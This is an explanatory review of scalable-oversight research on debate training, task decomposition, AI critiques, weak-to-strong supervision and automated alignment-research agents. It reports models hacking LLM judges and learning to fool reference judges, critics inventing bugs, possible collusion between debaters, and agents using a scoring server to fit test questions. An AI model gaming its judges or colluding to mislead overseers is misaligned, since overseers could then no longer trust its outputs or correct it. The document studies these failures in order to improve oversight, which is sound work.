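With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the judge's favourite is submitted 18% of the time instead of 2%.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Letting the critic also submit its most effective attempts made almost no difference on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs, where giving the model more time to think worked better than debate.

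This agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found with fixed models, where one critique accounted for most of the benefit. But it conflicts with preliminary runs in the DeepMind study, where debate with a frozen critic did no better than single-player RLAIF. The DeepMind team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside Alice.

The difference in methods may explain the conflicting results. Choosing among existing attempts can only make a model's existing behavior more frequent. Training can take a trick from almost never to almost always, as happened with Alice's impersonations. It can also spread a trick from one problem to others, which Gould and colleagues say their method cannot capture. The DeepMind team found signs that tricks spread easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, single-player training lost less of its reward on new problems than answer-key training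 did. They suggest that a judge's weak points are much the same across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

So a fixed critic may be good enough early on but fail later, once the solver has learned what the critic misses. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility, and their main analysis included only 28 questions. The difference matters in practice because a fixed critic is much easier for a developer to add to an existing training system than a second player that learns.

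### What sets the pace of judge hacking

The DeepMind team say reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). If they are right, debate should become more valuable whenever models improve faster than their judges. Their evidence is that a weaker judge failed sooner. But a weaker judge is worse in absolute terms as well as relative to the model, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the earlier failure.

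Wang (2026) tried to separate the effect of a judge's absolute ability from that of its lead over the model in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a study published in October that did not use debate. Wang trained two small models on school-level mathematics problems with eight judges, in twelve pairings. In one pairing the judge had about six times as many parameters as the model, and in another about five times. If the judge's lead determined how soon it was hacked, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but it was hacked three and a half times sooner. The second judge was larger and better in absolute terms, although its lead was smaller.

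Across all twelve pairings, models ended up hacking less when the judge was initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30) and could easily be due to chance. Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to rule out either explanation. More importantly for debate, only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they judge, which is the case scalable oversight is meant to address.

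Wang's finding does not contradict that of Lyu and colleagues, whose more accurate judge was easier to exploit, because the two studies concern different kinds of error. Lyu and colleagues' judges had a reference answer and accepted empty strings, while Wang's had none and accepted fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the model gives the total as 31, and the strongest of the main judges accepts it. The correct total is 41, and a critic could point out the error in one short sentence.

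If how quickly hacking develops depends on the judge's own quality, a developer can reduce hacking by using a better judge, and debate has to compete with that option. Wells and colleagues expect that companies may well want their most capable models as judges. In their experiment, when the judge was as capable as the debaters, debate no longer had a clear lead over single-player training. If the speed of hacking depends instead on the capability gap between judge and debaters, better judges help only while they keep up with the debaters.

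### How much this shows about current models

All the 2026 debate-training experiments used tasks with checkable answers. On such tasks a developer can do better by training directly on the answers, so nobody has yet shown a direct near-term payoff from training through debate. The results matter as evidence about tasks without an answer key, where developers already need model judges. The DeepMind team's examples include writing quality, open-ended research, and whether code that passes its tests is also easy to maintain.

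Debate could do worse on those tasks. A mathematical error is often short and decisive, so a critic limited to 100 words can point it out. With an essay or a research plan, a critic can always find something to complain about, and the judge cannot check the complaint by calculation. But results in mathematics may also understate what debate can do. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. After seeing a fault, the judge often had to work out the answer alone. If the task were to decide whether a piece of work contains a serious flaw, pointing out the flaw would be enough.

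The extra computing power debate requires counts against using it in the near term. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak than single-player training did, partly because the DeepMind team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Running single-player training for longer would not have helped, since its accuracy was falling. But a developer could have used the computing power for a stronger judge, or paid experts to check a few hundred answers and stopped training when accuracy began to drop. Both options are realistic today, but the study doesn't compare debate with either.

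The DeepMind team argue for starting with current models because debate works only if both sides are trying to win. Two copies of a model that was already badly misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. The team want to begin with models that are not inclined to collude and use debate to keep them that way. This is a reason to develop the method early even if the immediate gain is small, though no experiment has tested whether debate training keeps models from becoming inclined to collude.

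The next step is to train on fuzzy tasks, where it is hard to tell whether training worked. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics on tasks without checkable answers, but its critics help the writer revise and do not argue against the writer before a judge. For debate, the DeepMind team suggest training with a small judge and measuring progress with a more powerful one that isn't used in training. But this check can also fail. According to Wang, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models trained under reasoning judges scored well with a stronger reference judge partly because they had learned to write answers that fooled it.

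## Experiments with task decomposition and AI-written critiques

Researchers have tested amplification mostly in parts. One team ran the whole training cycle, but on toy problems that a program split up. Others had people or models work on pieces of real problems, or gave human judges an AI assistant without prescribing how to split the task. The simplest form of assistance is a written critique, which the second player in a debate also provides.

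### Toy problems and a hand-written split

Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after a number of steps, such as 13. The program that stood in for the human asked the model where six steps lead and where six more lead from there, then looked up the last step itself. The model then learned to answer the 13-step question directly.

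The model learned all five kinds of puzzle almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the program of how to split questions for each puzzle type, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because an answer at one level depends on several answers from the level below.

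The loss can be much larger when a model hasn't been trained on the task. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reports a test of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on nested arithmetic. At the lowest level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. Working in steps helped at every level, but at the third level it still gave only 17% accuracy, compared with 2% for direct answers. If a problem needs $n$ steps and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. With 100 steps and 99% accuracy on each, that chance is 37%.

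### People who see only one piece

Real problems don't come with a program for splitting them into parts. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a project on whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the overall task. In a trial in late 2018, players took turns on programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes before handing over to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. They solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone, according to *solving math problems by relay*. One player recalled that reading the notes from earlier players sometimes took the full ten minutes. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The trial is weak evidence about decomposition, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each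 have caused the difficulty.

Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step of the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed.

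Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw subclaims as well. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. Ought chose the pass mark for each condition after seeing the results. Under another plausible rule, accuracy with subclaims was 59%, so the evidence that splitting claims into subclaims helped is weak.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear, so the second expert had little to quote in reply. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence, which is hard to notice in a text one hasn't read.

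### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, a task that people are slow to judge. A fixed rule cut each novel into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. Human judges compared summaries using only the text the model had received at that step. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgements on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

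They tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020 and had people who had read the books rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, as did some human-written summaries. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones, and its summaries of whole books scored well below those it wrote at any single step.

Splitting the text caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The passage alone doesn't make clear that he wants a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A careful judge who saw only the passage could have approved that summary. Wu and colleagues also note that chapter summaries can miss themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to include.

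The experiment therefore made supervision take much less work, but it lowered the quality of the summaries. Wu and colleagues also left out the last part of the amplification cycle, which is training a model to go straight from book to summary. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it up to write a summary, but a person still needs the split to check the summary in an afternoon.

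### An unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching trial without prescribing a way to split the questions. Participants could chat freely with an assistant from Anthropic that often made mistakes. One group answered specialised exam questions, while the other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
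|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts, or for readers without a time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. Some worked out their own ways of splitting up the exam questions. They asked for definitions and individual facts first, then tested each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

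The trial was easier than real oversight in two ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants in each group because that person had done better alone than the model. This was necessary to keep the model more capable than the participants, but it also removed the people whom assistance was least likely to help.

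Participants were often confident in the answers they still got wrong. On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false statements that they could not check. An overseer who used confidence to decide which answers to recheck would have missed many of these errors.

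### Critiques of summaries and code

A model can point out problems without waiting for the overseer to ask the right question. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of short summaries. Reviewers who saw up to eight of these critiques reported about 50% more flaws than reviewers who saw none, and spent little extra time.

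Reviewers with assistance may have listed more flaws only because they accepted false complaints. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers with assistance found 45% of these planted flaws, while those without it found 27%. The writers of the summaries also judged the two groups' complaints about equally valid (71% and 73%). The critiques did help reviewers find real flaws, but they still missed more than half of the planted ones.

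*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written critiques of code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked several critiques of each program. OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had identified it, which is much harder with an ordinary program.

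CriticGPT found many more of the hidden bugs than paid human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments and, to a lesser extent, because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough.

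CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but included more invented ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but they did not catch more bugs than CriticGPT. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by deleting false claims, which works only while people can recognise them. This may be harder in debate, because a critic trained to win would be rewarded for inventing the problems that are hardest to dismiss, whereas CriticGPT invented bugs by mistake.

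McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people judge, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. But flagging suspect answers is also useful, because it helps developers decide where to focus limited reviewing time.

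This is fairly direct evidence of a near-term payoff. The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and critiques helped them find more faults in real output. However, McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved reviews produces a better model. They note that critics could introduce consistent errors, which would make the training worse. The programs they studied were also short, with only one file each, so they did not study bugs spread across files. The leak in the hospital example could be such a bug, since the crash report, filter and setting it depends on may be in three different files.

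Elasky and colleagues later found that one critique helped a model acting as judge about as much as a full debate did, which suggests that critiques remain useful with newer models. But their judges seemed to defer to the critic much of the time, so the same problem remains unsolved.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A critic is useful to an overseer only if it can explain the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues measured how far their models fell short of this by comparing two methods of choosing between two answers to the same question. In the first, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the answer with the less serious flaw won. If the model could explain everything it detected, the second method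 should have worked about as well as the first.

On the summaries, choosing by critique worked less well, and the gap showed no trend as models got larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also detected more flaws, so there was no sign that their ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. This is a problem for the idea that oversight will improve automatically as models do.

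The gap has at least two possible explanations. A model may recognise a bad summary, as an experienced editor does, without being able to identify a particular mistake. Barnes and Christiano had the same worry about experts' justified hunches in debate. Alternatively, the models may have learned only the kinds of criticism that people make, since Saunders and colleagues trained them to imitate human critiques. Better training could fix the second problem but might not the first.

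McAleese and colleagues give some reason for optimism about training. They estimate that training improved CriticGPT's detection of planted bugs as much as a roughly thirtyfold increase in pre-training compute would have. But they did not measure the gap between what CriticGPT detected and what it stated, so their result doesn't show whether training narrowed that gap.

### Problems that may not split

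John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the relevant question for amplification is whether researchers can solve alignment without meeting a problem that resists division. It isn't enough that people can divide up some problems, as they do with production in factories and markets. Every subproblem has to split in turn until each piece is simple, and a single failure can block the whole solution. A group can always match its best member by giving that person all the work, but then nobody else can check the work in small pieces.

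Finding a good way to split a task may itself be the hard part. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, reports that puzzles in standard problem-solving tests become trivially easy when someone splits them up in advance. It concludes that such tests measure people's ability to organise a problem into parts. This suggests that assistants are of limited use to an overseer who can't find a good split.

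A related objection is that a worker who answers one question and then leaves cannot notice when earlier knowledge unexpectedly becomes relevant. Someone who has worked on a problem for weeks may realize that an idea conflicts with something from the first day. Wu and colleagues' scattered details and Ought's missing evidence are small examples of this problem.

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that solving one difficulty with amplification seemed to make others worse, so he could see no version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. For example, splitting a task into small pieces makes each piece easy to check, but the pieces may not add up to expertise. Larger pieces need an assistant that is already powerful and therefore hard to check.

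Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one copy, the result is still a better target for training, and the cycle can repeat. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to suit parallel work. The copies also avoid the career incentives and departmental rivalries found in human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite these problems. On the size of the pieces, supporters answer that each model has to oversee only a slightly more capable successor.

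Supporters of amplification also say that small trials are not a fair test, because the theory concerns enormous trees of questions managed by software, which a few dozen people with ten minutes each can't reproduce. This is a reasonable defence of Ought's results, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any failure could be due to a tree that was too small. Christiano and colleagues' reply also depends on how errors accumulate. A gain of 10% per cycle is useful only if training doesn't pass on mistakes that later cycles build on. The toy puzzles couldn't test this, because their lowest-level answers were always correct.

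### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

Current AI agents often divide a task among copies of the same model and combine the results. This resembles a thought experiment from Ought, in which someone with 15 minutes to answer a question can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. If these agents do better than a single copy, that supports Christiano and colleagues' main assumption that coordinated copies can outperform one.

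That increases capability but may not improve oversight. In amplification, a person or a model trained to imitate one decides how to split the question and combine the answers, so the final answer is meant to reflect that person's judgement. An agent usually decides for itself what to delegate, and its developers may reward it only for the final result. A tutorial, also part of Ought's *Factored Cognition* project, distinguishes systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly from systems where people supervise only the outcome, and an agent with a thousand copies can belong to the second group.

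Successful delegation also doesn't fully answer the objection that some problems are hard to split. The copies can often read the same files and one another's notes, and one of them may keep most of the problem in view throughout. The judges in Ought's film-review test had none of these advantages, since each saw only a single step of an argument. These advantages probably make agents more capable, but the less isolated the pieces are, the harder it is for an overseer to check one without understanding the rest.

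Suppose the hospital's developer uses an agent that sends 200 copies of itself to inspect different parts of the program and then reports that no patient records leave the network. The report may well be more accurate than one from a single copy, but the overseer still has one afternoon to decide whether to accept its conclusion. The 200 partial reports would help if the overseer could trace a claim to a few lines of code, as readers of Wu and colleagues' summaries could trace a fact to a passage in the book.

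Developers could measure this benefit by planting leaks in programs, as McAleese and colleagues planted bugs. Some overseers would receive only the agent's final report, while others would also receive the partial reports, and both groups would have the same amount of time. Developers should sometimes instruct the agent to hide the leak, because otherwise an overseer could score well by trusting an honest agent. If the second group catches more of the false reports without rejecting more of the true ones, splitting the work has improved oversight.

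## Experiments with weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision relies on a stronger model to generalise beyond an overseer's flawed verdicts, whereas critiques and task splitting help the overseer reach better ones. Models play both teacher and student and a computer can score the result, so researchers have improved the scores quickly. It is less clear what those scores imply about human overseers.

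### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used a family of models built like GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. Smaller models labelled examples for larger ones on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The reward modelling task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training.

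Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different margins:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose | An added confidence loss |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR fell | A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next |
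| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train an assistant on it, so they did not test whether an assistant would learn to exploit its remaining errors.

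The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{teacher's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's current verdict}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a program an 80% chance of being safe, the student rates "leaks" as more likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target probability for "safe" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0, or 40%, so training now favours the student's answer. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened the performance of smaller students, presumably because they had fewer good answers of their own to strengthen.

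Other models have not benefited as reliably. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 as the teacher and Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, as the student. They measured accuracy on questions about science (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA):

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
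|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, plain training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher. The selective method trains the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, then uses the student's own label where it predicts that it can. This method gave the best result on all three tasks, but the student still fell 10 to 21 points short of the ceiling. Training the student to make this prediction also requires correct labels from other datasets.

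### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student can do better than its teacher even though it is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains this improvement by looking at each example's neighbours, the examples that resemble it.

Suppose the hospital's overseer wrongly labels one leaking program as safe, but correctly labels nine similar programs as leaking. A student that treats similar programs alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting some of the other nine wrong. Training penalises every disagreement with the labels, so the student gets the smallest penalty by contradicting the one bad label. A student will be more accurate than its teacher if most wrongly labelled examples are similar to many correctly labelled ones, and if the student usually gives similar examples the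 same answer.

Which examples count as similar depends on the student. In one of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's examples, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words, and it learns nothing more. A student that starts with a pretrained representation of what sentences mean does better than the rule and also does reasonably well on texts that contain neither word.

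The same reasoning explains when a student copies its teacher's errors. Suppose the overseer doesn't know about crash reports and labels every program that leaks through them as safe. The wrongly labelled programs resemble one another, so the student can fit every label by learning that leaks are unsafe except through crash reports. Training then does not push it to correct the mistake. A more capable student may be even better at learning the exception.

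Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a limit on the improvement in a much simpler setting. Their teacher is a small network with only one trainable layer, and its only flaw is its size. The student is an infinitely wide version of the same network. If $E$ is the squared error on a scale where a model that always outputs zero scores 1, then

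$$E_{\text{student}} \geq E_{\text{teacher}}^2$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best, and a teacher with an error of 0.5 can produce one with 0.25. With correct labels, the student could reach zero error, so the largest possible PGR, measured in error, is $(E - E^2)/E = 1 - E$ for a teacher with error $E$, or 90% for the first teacher and 50% for the second. In this setting, the largest share of the gap that a student can recover is therefore smaller when the teacher is weaker.

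Reaching the limit also requires stopping training at the right time. The student first picks up what the teacher got right and later the teacher's mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly. When the task mixes easy and hard parts, each part may need a different stopping time, in which case no single stopping time reaches the limit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar decline with another kind of network, where overtraining brought the student's error back to roughly the teacher's.

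Burns and colleagues found this pattern in language models. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often peaked and then fell before the student finished its first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the true peak would have added about 15 points of PGR compared with training to the end. But finding the true peak requires correct labels, and using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the true peak. Part of debate's advantage over ordinary AI feedback in the DeepMind experiment was that the stopping time mattered less, and weak-to-strong training has no equivalent protection.

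The formula does not give an upper limit for real language models. Oliveira and Paquette's student starts from zero and gets all its information about the task from the teacher, while a pretrained model already has relevant knowledge. They also derive the result for an approximation of the network, which closely matches their simulations, but leave a full proof of the match to others.

### Whether human teachers would do as well

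Besides noting that models may easily imitate people and that the pretraining text may contain test answers, Burns and colleagues had two reservations about their experiments. People may make different kinds of errors than small models do, and developers may build superhuman models in ways that change how those models generalise.

The worry about kinds of error is serious because people's mistakes tend to follow patterns. In the detective debates, long-winded speakers gained votes, and a student could easily learn to prefer the longer answer. In small experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. Still, we cannot apply results from small-model teachers to people without knowing how easily a student could learn people's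 errors.

In the 2023 data, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to copy its labels. This trend looks encouraging, but it may only reflect the large models' lack of practice at imitating small ones. For a student trained by human overseers, "what this reviewer would say" may be as natural a concept as "what is true". The confidence loss would then offer little protection, since the student could be as confident about the reviewer's verdict as about the facts.

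*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with real people. The task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a pretrained model could reach 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. This may be because the model imitated people, or because it received almost no information about the task, since the prompt had only 48 labelled examples and only 53.8% of the labels were correct.

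Critics also suspect that the student learns little from the teacher and mostly uses knowledge from pretraining. Much of the evidence supports this. On many tasks in the 2023 experiments, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as training them on a full set of labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 471 snapshots of two open models, taken at successive stages of pretraining, on labels from a smaller model. The earliest snapshots did not outperform their teachers. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off.

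Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a simple linear classifier could predict the right answers from the snapshot's activations. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because their students were linear classifiers attached to frozen snapshots. If such a classifier does poorly when trained on correct labels, it is unlikely to do well when trained on weak ones.

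Supporters can accept most of this, since they never expected a weak teacher to supply new skills. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically that a student can learn easy features from the teacher while drawing on pretraining for features that the teacher cannot capture. The objection does limit the range of tasks on which the method should work. A model can recognise an insecure program because its training text contained many examples and discussions of such programs, but it may have no comparable source for judging whether a new alignment technique will work reliably.

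One small experiment suggests that a student doesn't need to have seen the answers in this form. Burns and colleagues took models pretrained on unlabelled images and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students did considerably better than AlexNet. But dogs and aeroplanes look different, so a model can learn to tell them apart without labels, while sound and unsound research may be harder to separate this way.

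### Better labels, or none

One way to keep a student from copying systematic errors is to remove them before training. Lang, Huang and Li tried this in 2025 by using debates to help train the weak model, and they reported better results on the language benchmarks. However, the earlier experiments on judges suggest this could backfire. If the debaters mislead the weak model in a consistent way, its labels may contain fewer errors but ones that are easier for the student to learn. Comparing PGR on ordinary benchmark questions wouldn't reveal this unless the debaters had a reason to mislead.

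Wen, Ankner and colleagues went in the other direction and dropped the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that make sense together according to the pretrained model:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and ask the model which label best fits the ones already assigned.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked correct.
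4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, revisiting earlier labels, then train the model on the finished set.

The score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which happens when the labels all follow one concept that the model recognises. The second term helps rule out trivial solutions, such as labelling everything "true".

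Models trained with this method scored within about one percentage point of models trained on correct labels at checking school mathematics (77.0% against 78.1%), spotting common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%) and the blog task (79.7% against 80.5%). At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels. To test whether wrong labels do little harm in general, Wen, Ankner and colleagues made equally accurate sets of labels with errors placed at random, which worked much less well. The method's own errors probably do less harm because they match what the model would already predict, so training on them changes little.

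The same property means that nobody controls which concept the method finds. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods of this kind on less favorable data. Some of their datasets had a feature more prominent than truth, such as political leaning. Others were unbalanced or included questions that the model could not give a well-defined answer to. No method worked reliably across these problems, and combining methods only partly helped.

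*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) derives a similar condition from theory. It treats debate and coherence maximisation as ways of finding the answers that best fit together according to a pretrained model, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the model already approximates whatever produced the data well. If the model had a coherent but mistaken view of a subject, self-improvement would make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

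Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried the method at production scale, the closest this line of work has come to a near-term payoff. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

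If the result holds up, developers could need much less human labelling. The unsupervised assistant only matched the human-supervised one, so this is not yet evidence of better supervision. The scores also came from another Claude-based reward model, which may share preferences with the model that wrote the labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the project's original announcement, an unsupervised assistant built on the older Haiku 3.5 had outperformed its human-supervised counterpart, but that lead did not persist in the later test.

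### Nine AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate research on weak-to-strong supervision. They used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both open Qwen models. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%.

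Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had a separate computing environment and could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 97%. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents did best when the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it led them to run full experiments before doing a small test of the underlying assumption.

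One of the discovered methods, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues call EM posterior, reached 78%. It treats the teacher as a witness of varying reliability:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of each kind, based on signs such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
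3. Combine the student's preference with the teacher's label to get a probability that each reply is better.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeat once more.

Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

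$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 73\%$$

The method therefore mostly overrides the teacher's choice. If the student had no preference, the same calculation would give A only 40%, and the teacher's choice would stand. Most of the method's effect comes from the student's own preference, so it resembles unsupervised elicitation more than the plain training of 2023.

The comparison with the human researchers is loose, because they tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, which let them use the test questions to choose between methods. When a team tries hundreds of variations and keeps the best, some of its lead is luck on those particular questions.

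The results on other tasks are therefore more informative than the 97%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, allowing only the settings to change. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, about twice the human-tuned score there. The other reached 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think it failed because it relies heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which are much weaker on code.

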